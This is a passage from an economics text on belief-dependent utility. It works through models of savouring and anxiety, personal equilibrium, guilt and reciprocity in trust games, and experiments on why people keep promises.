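The kiss is worth most when delayed by two or three days. A longer wait adds little savouring, because the feeling is faint until the event is near, while discounting keeps reducing the value of everything. For a brief event, some delay is worthwhile whenever α is greater than r. Delay is less attractive for lasting events, because postponing them loses more value than the extra savouring adds.

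If u is −1, the outcome is a shock, and the same figures apply with a minus sign. This person would rather have the shock now than at any time in the next two weeks, but would delay it for more than two weeks if she could. Loewenstein sees this pattern in people who avoid the dentist for as long as possible, then ask for the first available appointment when a reminder arrives.

The formula fits each of the survey's curves separately better than it fits both together. Since r and δ describe the person, they should be the same for the kiss and the shock, and only α may differ. But the kiss had lost value by the time the delay reached a year, while the shock kept getting worse as the delay grew from one year to ten. One person's r and δ could hardly produce both curves, though an average over 30 different people might.

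Savouring also makes the value of one event depend on others. When Loewenstein offered students a French dinner this weekend or next, 84% chose to wait. When he added a lobster dinner on the third weekend to both options, 57% wanted the French dinner this weekend. Discounted utility does not allow this reversal, because the third weekend is the same under both options. The rule they broke is the independence axiom's counterpart for choices over time, but it has a weaker justification. Unlike the two results of a coin toss, all three weekends will happen, so someone who can look forward to the lobster has less need to save the French dinner.

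### Putting it off again

When the day of the kiss arrives, the person is in the same position as at the start, so it seems she should postpone it for another three days. Loewenstein calls this reverse time inconsistency, because most people who abandon a plan do so to enjoy something sooner. He mentions children who hoard Halloween sweets until the sweets go stale. But someone who keeps postponing will stop believing her own plans, and she cannot savour a kiss she doesn't expect to get. This gives her a reason to keep to the date, though the reason depends on how one lapse affects her later confidence.

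Cosaert and Potoms (2024), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves*, remove the inconsistency by assuming that the weight on anticipation increases towards the end of the planning period, to make up for the shorter time left for savouring. They then test the model on a year of quarterly spending by Spanish households. A version with only anticipation and present enjoyment fits about two thirds of the data. Among the households it fits, spending on restaurants, cinema and long-distance travel shows the strongest signs of savouring. The test treats spending that rises towards the end of the year as a sign of savouring, but a household might also spend more then because its income has risen. They check how sensitive their results are to such shocks and still find support for the richer models, although spending data do not measure what people felt.

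### Mental states as outcomes

Loewenstein's events were certain. In 2001, the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proposed a theory for uncertain ones, which they called psychological expected utility. It has four steps:

1. Describe an option as a lottery over material outcomes, including when the agent will learn each part of the result.
2. Assign a mental state to each date, given what has happened so far and what she believes about the rest. For example, she may be calm if she knows what is coming and anxious if she does not.
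3. Replace the material lottery with the lottery over mental states that it produces.
4. Apply the axioms of expected utility theory to lotteries of this second kind, and rank options by the expected utility of the mental states.

Suppose a woman will choose between two investments after a waiting period. The safe one pays 10. The risky one pays 0 or 24 with equal chance, drawn after she chooses. If she expects during the wait to choose the risky one, her anxiety is as bad for her as losing 3.

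| During the wait she expects to | Takes the safe option | Takes the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe option | 10 | 12 |
| Take the risky option | 7 | 9 |

Before the wait, she compares a calm wait followed by the safe option (10) with an anxious wait followed by the risky one (9), and she plans to choose the safe option. Once the wait is over, she can no longer change whether she was anxious. The risky option is now worth 2 more than the safe one in both rows, so she takes it. If she foresees this, she is anxious for the whole wait and ends up with 9. She would therefore pay up to 1 at the start to be bound to the safe option.

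Her utility function is the same throughout. She cares as much about anxiety after the wait as before it, but her later choice can no longer affect how anxious she was. The axioms govern how she ranks lotteries over mental states, and she satisfies them both times. They don't require her later choice to match a plan she made when she could still affect more of her feelings. As with the sophisticated Ruth, her difficulty comes from choosing afresh at each point.

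She also violates independence if we look only at payoffs. Suppose a coin toss, also held after the wait, leaves her with nothing on tails whichever option she has committed to. Committing to the safe option now gives her a half chance of 10, worth 5 − 3 = 2. Committing to the risky one gives her a quarter chance of 24, worth 6 − 3 = 3. She therefore prefers the safe option without the toss and the risky one with it, because the toss makes her anxious in either case and the safe option no longer offers a calm wait. Ruth's choices between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000 follow the same pattern. In terms of mental states there is no violation, because 10 after a calm wait and 10 after an anxious wait are different outcomes.

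Foresight makes her worse off, because if she had wrongly expected to play safe, she would have waited calmly and then gambled, which is worth 12. A resolute agent would plan to play safe, do so, and get 10. But she would face the same doubt as the person in Kavka's toxin puzzle, because her calm comes from expecting to take the safe option, and once the wait is over, she gains nothing by taking it.

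### Expectations that fulfil themselves

In this example, anxiety is subtracted from the payoff and has no other effect, so we can work out her final choice without knowing what she expected. Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, considers cases in which earlier expectations change how good the later outcomes are. Suppose that someone who expected a safe 10 minds getting nothing by an extra 6. After a calm wait, the risky option is then worth ½ · (0 − 6) + ½ · 24 = 9, and the table becomes:

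| During the wait she expects to | Takes the safe option | Takes the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe option | 10 | 9 |
| Take the risky option | 7 | 9 |

We can no longer start with the last choice, because it depends on what she expected, and what she expected depends on her last choice. Kőszegi's solution is personal equilibrium. An expectation and a choice form a personal equilibrium if the choice is best for her given the expectation, and the expectation is correct. In this example there are two. If she expects to play safe, she does, and if she expects to gamble, she gambles. The first is worth 10 and the second 9, but preferring the first is not enough to bring it about, because if she expects to gamble, gambling is her best choice.

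His example of a shopper works in the same way. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth $50 to her, and she also compares what she gets with what she expected. A gain relative to her expectations adds its value again, and a loss subtracts twice its value. The shoes are priced at $60. If she had expected to buy them, buying is worth 50 − 60 = −10 and going without is worth −100 + 60 = −40, because she feels the loss of the shoes more than the gain of the money, so she buys. If she had not expected to buy them, going without is worth 0 and buying is worth −10 + 50 − 120 = −80, so she doesn't buy. With these numbers, any price between about $33 and $75 gives two equilibria, and her tastes alone do not determine what she will do.

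In work with Matthew Rabin, Kőszegi suggested that a person can select the best of the plans that she would carry out. He thinks this is often, but not always, plausible. Someone who expects little from life may lack the energy to study or exercise, and so get little from life. She would be better off as an optimist, but she cannot become one just by wanting to.

Options that a person never takes can also affect her choice. Kőszegi describes an athlete recovering from a knee operation who would like to look forward to training hard. If she can also train half-heartedly, she knows she would be tempted to, which spoils her optimism, and she ends up not training at all. If a session with a motivating trainer replaces that option, she trains hard on her own, because she knows she would turn to the trainer before giving up and so cannot sincerely expect to give up. An observer who recorded only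 her results would think her preference between training and not training had reversed.

Expectations also affect what news a person wants. A job seeker is equally likely to get a wonderful job, a mediocre one or a dreadful one. She dislikes disappointments more than she likes pleasant surprises, and the difference is greatest when the wonderful and dreadful jobs are both possible. Her expected loss is the sum, over every pair of jobs, of their probabilities multiplied together and by this difference. If the differences are 24 for wonderful and dreadful, 2 for wonderful and mediocre, and 1 for mediocre and dreadful, her loss is (24 + 2 + 1)/9 = 3 if she waits without news and zero if she hears the full result now. If she hears only whether she got the mediocre job, her expected loss is 4, because two times out of three she is left with an even chance of the two extremes, which carries a loss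 of 6. She therefore prefers full news to no news, and no news to partial news. The Kreps–Porteus formula cannot produce this ranking if she also wants to know the result of every gamble between the two extreme jobs.

Kőszegi proves that, under a mild assumption about utility, his agent's choices can differ in only three ways from those of someone who maximises the expected utility of material outcomes. She may have several self-fulfilling expectations that differ in value, she may be unwilling to carry out her favourite plan, or she may care about news that she cannot use. If none of these applies, some ordinary utility function accounts for all her choices, however much she savours or dreads. Many people who feel anxious may therefore choose just as the standard theory predicts.

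### Anxiety without mental states

In Caplin and Leahy's model, the agent ranks mental states, which nobody can offer her directly. They have suggested surveys, physiological measurements and brain scans as evidence. Epstein (2008), in *Living with Risk*, relies only on choices. His agent chooses among lotteries and among menus of lotteries from which she will pick later, and all his axioms are conditions on these choices.

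There are three dates, and all prizes arrive at the last. Epstein compares how the agent ranks two lotteries today if both will be resolved at the last date, and how she ranks them today if both will be resolved at the middle date. His central axiom, expected stationarity, connects these rankings to her wish to bind herself. She prefers committing to p over leaving herself a choice between p and q exactly when

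- she prefers p to q if both are resolved late, and
- she prefers q to p if both are resolved early.

The reasoning is that by the middle date, a lottery resolved at the last date is one step away. If the date itself makes no difference, the agent will then judge that lottery as she now judges one resolved at the middle date. The woman with the two investments fits the axiom. She prefers the safe option when the draw is far off and the gamble when it is near, so she would pay to commit to the safe option in advance.

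An agent with Kreps–Porteus preferences never pays to restrict her later choices. Today she may prefer the safe option if the draw is two steps away, but the gamble if the draw is one step away. If the draw is two steps away today, though, she expects to refuse the gamble tomorrow too, when the draw is one step away. Her plans are consistent only because her attitude to a risk one step away changes with the date. Epstein finds this unnatural in someone who is supposed to be anxious about living with risk, though he accepts that people may want early news for other reasons, such as planning. He also points out that an observer who sees only how she ranks lotteries that leave her no later choice cannot tell the two theories apart.

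Epstein defines anxiety as preferring to have a risk resolved early even when one can do nothing with the news. He proves that a person is anxious about a risk, in this sense, exactly when she would never pay to bind herself to keep it rather than take a sure amount. She may pay to bind herself to insure her house now, because she fears that, nearer the end of the danger period, she will no longer think insurance worth the price. Someone who enjoys a risk might instead bind herself to keep a lottery ticket, because she wants weeks of hope and knows she would be willing to sell the ticket the night before the draw. On Epstein's account, one person is at least as anxious as another if she pays to commit to insurance whenever the other does.

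Someone whose preferences satisfy these axioms cares about the length of the wait, but she need not feel anything. A calm person who thought it bad to live under a threat could make all the same choices. Epstein's account of why such choices are rational does not depend on emotion either. He treats the time spent living with a risk as part of what one chooses, along with the average payoff and how widely payoffs vary. He compares the agent to someone who likes coffee only with sugar and knows that the sugar will soon run out. She has good reason to drink coffee now, and it would not be a mistake for her to prefer orange juice later.

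### Declining a test

Huntington's disease is a hereditary brain disorder that cuts healthy life expectancy to about fifty. An inexpensive genetic test shows with certainty whether someone will develop it. Yet fewer than one in ten people at risk take the test before they have symptoms, according to the working paper that Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey later published as *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013). An agent who cared only about material outcomes would have no reason to refuse the test, because she could use the result to decide when to retire, how much to save and whether to have children.

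A dislike of bad news could explain this. Someone may prefer not to know if she finds an even chance of the disease much easier to live with than certainty of having it, and only a little worse than certainty of being healthy. But she should then plan for an even chance. Oster and colleagues found that untested people were optimistic about their risk and made decisions about work, savings and children as if they did not have the disease, while people with confirmed Huntington's behaved quite differently. This is evidence against the assumption of correct expectations, which Kőszegi's model shares with most of the others here, but not against the idea that beliefs affect well-being.

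Oster and colleagues explain their findings with a model by Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, in which people hold the beliefs that are best for them overall. Optimism makes the years before any symptoms happier but leads to worse decisions, and the most useful belief balances these effects. A test would destroy the optimism. Oster and colleagues show that the model reproduces the observed behaviour with reasonable parameter values, and regard the data as strong evidence against the standard assumptions. Causation might also run in the other direction, since someone who is already convinced that she is healthy, for whatever reason, will see little point in a test, even if the thought of the disease does not trouble her.

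People at higher risk were more likely to take the test. Epstein considers the opposite intuitive, that people seek news when it is probably good and avoid it when it is probably bad, and he builds his model to allow this. But people at higher risk have more to plan for and probably find it harder to remain optimistic, so the result does not show that they dread bad news any less.

### Is a feeling a reason?

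Savage's definition counts an anxious month as part of the outcome, as it would a month of headaches. But unlike an ordinary outcome, which follows from an act, the anxiety depends on what the agent expected to do before she acted. Someone with correct expectations can reach only two of the four cells in the first investment table, because she cannot wait calmly and then take a gamble she always knew she would take. Savage's theory would require her to rank all four.

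Correct expectations rule out the other two cells, so her own choices cannot fully reveal how she ranks them beforehand. Kőszegi illustrates this with two people, one who cares only about what she will get and one who cares only about what she expects to get. With correct expectations they make the same choice in every problem, so we can't tell whether someone wants a holiday or just wants to look forward to one. He suggests asking a representative who knows her preferences and chooses for her. The representative can let her expect a holiday she won't get, or surprise her with one.

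Whether a feeling can justify a preference also depends on where the feeling comes from. In Loewenstein's formula, savouring and dread are proportional to u, the utility of the event itself. There would be nothing to savour in a kiss worth nothing, and dread cannot be what makes a shock bad. These feelings can justify wanting the event earlier or later, or wanting not to think about it, but only because the person already wants the event or wants to avoid it. By contrast, a woman's fear of lifts she knows to be safe does not rest on a judgement that they are dangerous, but it still gives her a reason to take the stairs.

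The investor is more like the woman who fears lifts. Once the wait is over, she judges the gamble to be worth 2 more than the safe payment, so her anxiety cannot reflect a judgement that the risk is not worth taking. We can therefore treat it as an unpleasant feeling to avoid at the least expense, like the regret that a pill could prevent. If she could bind herself to the safe option for free, she should pay up to 2 for a pill that kept her calm, since she could then take the gamble instead. If she could not bind herself, she would gamble anyway, and the pill would be worth 3 to her. If she still refused it, her reason would be the one Epstein describes, which concerns the risk and not the feeling.

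Calm that depends on a false belief is harder to classify. Someone who declines the Huntington's test may gain twenty good years from thinking that she is healthy, and those years are as real as any other consequence. She can cite them as a reason for declining the test but not as a reason for believing that she is healthy, even though she relies on that belief to decide when to retire.

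## Utility that depends on beliefs in games

The anxious investor cared about her own expectations. When people's choices affect one another, they may also care what others expect of them, or what others meant by an action. The diner who tips because the waiter expects it is one example. In another, from *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009), Cleo pushes Dan over. Dan would like to empty a bucket of water over her if she meant to do it, but would rather forgive her if she was trying to hug him.

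### Payoffs at the end of the game

Game theorists draw a game as a decision tree in which more than one person moves. At each end point they write each player's utility for the complete sequence of actions leading there. These utilities can reflect many concerns about process, because two sequences can give everyone the same money and still differ in utility. But each sequence has only one utility per player, so players' beliefs can affect which actions they choose but not how much they value the result.

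A taxi passenger's guilt does not fit this scheme. Let w be the money she has, m the tip she pays, and μ the tip she thinks the driver expects. Suppose her utility is

w − m − 2·max(μ − m, 0).

Each dollar she tips below μ, the tip she thinks the driver expects, saves her $1 but lowers her utility by 2 through guilt, so she tips exactly μ. If she has $40, her utility from paying no tip is 40 when she thinks the driver expects nothing and 30 when she thinks he expects $5, so no single number can represent her utility at the end point where she pays nothing.

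In 1989 the economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti proposed a theory of psychological games, in which a player's utility depends on her beliefs as well as on the actions taken. These include beliefs about what others will do, about what others believe, and so on without end. In equilibrium, each player does what is best given her beliefs, and all these beliefs are correct. Kőszegi's personal equilibrium applied the same idea to a single agent.

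Beliefs about beliefs also appear in ordinary games, such as an auction in which no bidder knows how much the others want a painting. Those beliefs concern facts settled before play begins, whereas payoffs in a psychological game depend on beliefs about the play itself, so the theorist has to work out the payoffs and the choices together.

Geanakoplos and his co-authors illustrated this with a man who can act boldly or timidly while a friend looks on. Let β be the probability of boldness that he thinks she expects. Acting boldly is worth 2 − β to him, and acting timidly is worth 3(1 − β). If he thinks she expects boldness, acting boldly is worth 1 and acting timidly is worth 0, so he acts boldly. If he thinks she expects timidity, the values are 2 and 3, so he acts timidly. Both cases are equilibria, and there is a third at β = ½, where both options are worth 1.5. Only the man makes a choice,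 yet each option is strictly better than the other when he thinks his friend expects it, which cannot happen in an ordinary decision.

### Guilt in a trust game

Battigalli and Dufwenberg use a small game to study guilt. If Ann does not trust Bob, they get $1 each. If she does, Bob can either split $4 equally with her or keep it all. If Bob cared only about money, he would keep it all, so Ann would not trust him, and each would get $1 instead of $2.

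Now suppose Bob dislikes letting Ann down, and his utility is

his money − θ·max(0, what Ann expected − what she gets),

where θ measures how much guilt he feels per dollar. Let α be the probability that Ann assigns to his sharing. If she trusts him, she expects 2α dollars. Sharing is then worth 2 to Bob, and grabbing is worth 4 − 2θα. He cannot see α, so he uses his estimate of it, β, and shares if β is greater than 1/θ.

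In equilibrium, α and β are equal and correct. If Ann is sure he will share, grabbing is worth 4 − 2θ to him and sharing is worth 2, so he shares if θ is at least 1. If she is sure he will grab, he can't let her down, so grabbing is worth 4 and he grabs, however prone to guilt he is. The expectation that he will grab is therefore self-fulfilling for any θ, while the expectation that he will share is self-fulfilling only if θ is at least 1. With θ = 2.5, for example, grabbing is worth −1 to him if she was sure he would share and 4 if she was sure he would grab.

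Ann trusts him only if 2α is at least 1. If she expects him to grab, she keeps her dollar, and her expectation is never tested. So people with the same tastes and options may end up with $2 each or $1 each, depending on what each thinks the other expects. When θ is above 1, there is also an equilibrium in which α = 1/θ and Bob is indifferent.

### Returning kindness

In 1993 Matthew Rabin proposed a model in which people will give up money to help those who mean well by them and to hurt those who mean harm. Whether Ann means well depends on what she thinks her action will lead to, so this concern also depends on beliefs. Rabin's model covers games in which everyone moves at once. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger later adapted the idea to games in which players take turns. Each player then maximises

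money + θ·(own kindness)·(believed kindness of the other).

The product is positive when both people are kind and when both are unkind, so it pays to answer like with like.

In the trust game, we can measure a player's kindness as what she gives minus the midpoint between the most and the least she could have given. Sharing gives Ann $2 and grabbing gives her nothing, so Bob's kindness is 1 if he shares and −1 if he grabs. If Ann doesn't trust him, he gets $1. If she does, he thinks she expects him to end up with 2β + 4(1 − β) = 4 − 2β. The midpoint is 2.5 − β, so her kindness in trusting him is 1.5 − β. It falls as β rises because the surer he thinks she is that he will share, the less he thinks she expects him to get.

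Sharing is now worth 2 + θ(1.5 − β) to Bob, and grabbing is worth 4 − θ(1.5 − β). With θ = 4/3, he shares if β is below ¾ and grabs if it is above. If Ann expects him to share, her trust looks self-interested and he grabs, but if she expects him to grab, her trust looks generous and he shares. Both expectations would therefore be wrong, and the only equilibrium is at β = ¾. Guilt has the opposite effect, making Bob more willing to share when Ann expects him to.

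### Beliefs that change during play

Geanakoplos and his co-authors let utility depend on beliefs, but only on those players hold before the game begins. Battigalli and Dufwenberg let it depend on beliefs that players revise after each move, and on other players' beliefs and plans.

Ann's trust gives Bob information. A rational Ann trusts him only if α is at least ½, so if Bob thinks she is rational, he infers from her trust that β should be at least ½. With θ = 2.5, grabbing is then worth at most 1.5, so he shares. If Ann can follow this reasoning, she trusts him. Theorists call the argument forward induction because Bob uses it to interpret a move that Ann has already made.

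| Bob's θ | Expectations that fulfil themselves | After forward induction |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | He grabs | He grabs |
| Between 1 and 2 | He shares, or he grabs | Either |
| Above 2 | He shares, or he grabs | He shares |

In the last row, the equilibrium in which Bob would grab holds only if he would see Ann's trust as a mistake and still believe that she expects him to grab.

Options that Ann never uses can strengthen the inference. Suppose she can also trust Bob with a smaller sum of $3, which he can again share or grab. Sharing would give her $1.50, and she could have $1 for certain, so she would choose this only if she thought the chance of his sharing was at least ⅔. If θ is above 1.5, Bob would infer this belief from her choice and share. Ann can therefore count on $1.50, and will trust him with the $4 only if she thinks the chance of his sharing that is at least ¾. Bob can infer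 this too, and it is enough to make him share. So she trusts him with the $4, and forward induction now leads to trust and sharing for any θ above 1.5 instead of 2. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show that with L such sums, evenly spaced up to $4, this holds for any θ above 1 + 1/L.

Bob's guilt can also depend on Ann's plans. Suppose that Ann could throw away her share after Bob gives it to her, and that she planned to do so. She then expected to end up with nothing, so Bob does not let her down by grabbing. A record of the players' actions would omit her plan, because she never got to carry it out.

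### An experiment on promises

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested the guilt model on students in California. Player A could choose Out, which gave each player $5, or In, which left the decision to player B. B could keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gave B $10, and gave A $12 unless the die showed a one, in which case A got nothing. Because of the die, a player A who got nothing could not tell whether B had rolled.

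Rolling pays A $10 on average. If τ is B's estimate of the probability that A assigns to rolling, and γ measures B's sensitivity to guilt, not rolling is worth 14 − 10γτ to B, and rolling is worth 10. Players in role B with a higher τ should therefore roll more often.

In some sessions one player could first send the other a written message. If everyone cared only about money, this would change nothing.

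| | A chose In | B chose to roll | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| Message from B | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| Message from A | 67% | 39% | 26% |

Messages from B had a similar effect when Out paid $7 each. The share of pairs who cooperated then rose from 8% to 31%.

After the players chose, the experimenters asked each A to guess how many B's had chosen to roll, and each B to guess the average guess of the A's who had chosen In. They paid $5 for a guess within five percentage points. In all five versions of the experiment, the B's who rolled made higher guesses than those who did not. For example, when B's could send messages and Out paid $5, the average guess was 73% among B's who rolled and 45% among those who did not.

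Across both payoffs, 79% of the B's who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise. The kindness model does not easily explain this difference, because if A believes the promise, choosing In is less generous and B has less reason to return the favour.

The guilt model explains the direction of the effect but perhaps not its size. B's who had promised guessed 63% on average and the others guessed 55%, a small gap compared with the difference in their behaviour. The B's who promised may also have been the ones who already intended to roll.

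### Keeping one's word

People might instead dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. Charness and Dufwenberg doubt that this explains much. A fixed dislike of lying would not make B's with higher guesses more likely to roll. They also found that, after controlling for guesses, B's who could send a message were no more likely to roll than B's who could only receive one. However, 18 of the 42 B's who could send messages in this comparison made no promise, which would dilute any effect of promising. The correlation between guesses and choices may also arise because someone who means to roll assumes that others expect it of her. When other experimenters told people what their partners expected, the correlation between those expectations and generosity was close to zero.

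Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two explanations by switching partners. Pairs of students exchanged messages, and a computer then picked one student from each pair to make B's choice, with the same amounts in euros. In half of the pairs, the computer also replaced the other student with someone from a different pair. The student making the choice knew about the switch and could read the newcomer's earlier messages. The newcomer did not know, so a promise she had received should have raised her expectations just as much as if she still had the same partner.

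Among students who had promised to roll, 73% did so when they kept their partner, but only 54% did when they faced a newcomer who had received a promise from someone else. Their estimates of what the partner expected were almost the same in the two cases (0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1). If people keep promises in order to meet expectations, the students should have been as ready to honour someone else's promise to their new partner as one they had made themselves. When the newcomer had received no promise, the estimate fell to 0.62, but 52% still rolled.

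Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping their own promises. He adds that they may still keep them to avoid guilt, if they feel guilty about breaking an obligation rather than about disappointing someone. His results do not rule out a separate effect of expectations. Estimates of what the partner expected still predicted choices after he accounted for promises and switching, though this might again be because people think others can foresee what they will do.

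Another experiment is evidence against the idea that people keep promises simply because they dislike breaking their word. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let players send either a bare, ready-made promise or nothing, and players behaved much as they did without messages. Charness and Dufwenberg think the results mainly support guilt aversion, with some support for an aversion to lying. A ready-made promise may raise few expectations, or sending one may not feel like giving one's word.

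### What the theory gives up

Belief-dependent utility tends to increase the number of equilibria. If a taxi passenger tips whatever she thinks the driver expects, any tip from nothing to all her money can be an equilibrium. Her tastes alone do not determine the tip, so a theorist who wants to predict it must also explain where the driver's expectation comes from.

Backward induction also needs more than the end points. In an ordinary game, the analyst starts with Bob's choice and compares two numbers. Here one of those numbers contains β, which depends on what Ann expected at the start, and her expectation depends on what Bob will choose. The analyst can still fix everyone's beliefs, solve the resulting ordinary game backwards, and check whether the solution makes those beliefs correct. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that at least one set of beliefs passes this test if utility varies continuously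 with beliefs, but the analyst has to search for it. In a few cases beliefs make no difference. For example, in the kindness model Bob always grabs if θ is below ⅔ and always shares if it is above 2.

Beliefs are also hard to observe. Guilt makes Bob share if θβ is greater than 1, so if he shares, he may be very prone to guilt or merely sure that Ann was counting on him. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to ask what he believes. Charness and Dufwenberg accept that the guesses they collected are only a rough measure, and that the B's guessed about the average A, not their own partner. The players don't see what others expected either, although with practice they can learn how people behave.

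The general theory requires an infinite series of beliefs about beliefs. Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019) acknowledge in *Incorporating Belief-Dependent Motivation in Games* that the theory is abstract and gives little guidance on how to model a particular emotion.

### Two versions of consequentialism

Whether players with these concerns are consequentialists depends on what counts as a consequence. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* assigns a consequence to every combination of the players' strategies, where a strategy is a plan for the whole game. Game theorists usually take the consequence to be the resulting sequence of actions. A chess player might use a coarser description that treats all wins alike. Someone who cares whether Barbara would have shouted at him needs a finer description than the sequence of actions.

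The paper assumes that a player has a ranking of her strategies for each belief she might hold about what the others will do. It then defines two versions of consequentialism:

- Preference-based: her ranking of two strategies depends only on the probabilities with which they lead to each consequence. If two beliefs give the same probabilities for both strategies, she must rank the strategies the same way under both beliefs.
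- Utility-based: there is a single utility function on consequences such that, whatever she believes, she ranks her strategies by expected utility.

The second version implies the first, because a strategy's expected utility depends only on the probabilities of its consequences. A three-player game shows that the first does not imply the second. The first player has three strategies, the second chooses e or f, and the third chooses g or h without seeing exactly what the others did. The table lists the resulting sequences of actions, labelled z₁ to z₈, with the first player's utility in brackets.

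| First player's strategy | e and g | f and g | e and h | f and h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then c | z₁ (−1) | z₃ (0) | z₁ (1) | z₄ (0) |
| a, then d | z₅ (0) | z₂ (0) | z₆ (0) | z₂ (0) |
| b | z₇ (0) | z₇ (0) | z₈ (0) | z₈ (0) |

She satisfies the preference-based version. The probabilities of the consequences of any two of her strategies determine what she believes. For instance, "a, then c" gives the probabilities of the second and fourth columns, and "b" gives the total for each pair of columns, so subtraction gives the probabilities of the other two. Two different beliefs therefore never give the same probabilities for both strategies, and the requirement rules nothing out. The same thing happened when we split Maurice's holidays, because his choices then had no outcomes in common and transitivity could not restrict them.

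But no utility function on consequences fits her preferences. In the first column she prefers b to "a, then c", so z₇ must have a higher utility than z₁. In the third column she has the opposite preference, so z₁ must have a higher utility than z₈, and z₇ must therefore have a higher utility than z₈. But she is indifferent between b and "a, then d" in the second and fourth columns, so z₇ and z₈ must both have the same utility as z₂, and therefore as each other. The utility-based version requires such comparisons to be consistent across all her strategies, while the preference-based version requires consistency only within each pair of strategies.

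When consequences are sequences of actions, the two versions coincide if the player has only two strategies, if everyone sees all earlier moves, or if there are only two players and neither forgets what she knew or did. The proof also assumes that an expected utility formula represents the player's preferences in the broad sense that the table does, and that none of her strategies is weakly dominated. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy is never worse and sometimes better.

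The trust game between Ann and Bob meets all three conditions, but if Bob feels guilt and consequences include only actions, he satisfies neither version. Suppose he is certain that Ann will trust him. Each choice then leads to the same sequence of actions whatever Ann expects, but with θ = 2.5 he grabs if β is 0.2 and shares if it is 0.9. He is a consequentialist only if consequences also include Ann's expectations. The description of a consequence then includes the probability of Bob's own action, much as "lost a fair toss" includes the odds of the toss. In equilibrium, he could never reach the consequence "grabbed when Ann was certain he would share".

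If he shares only because he gave his word, he satisfies both versions without any such addition, because sending the message is one of the actions in the sequence. So if Vanberg is right about why people keep promises, ordinary payoffs at the end points can explain their behavior.
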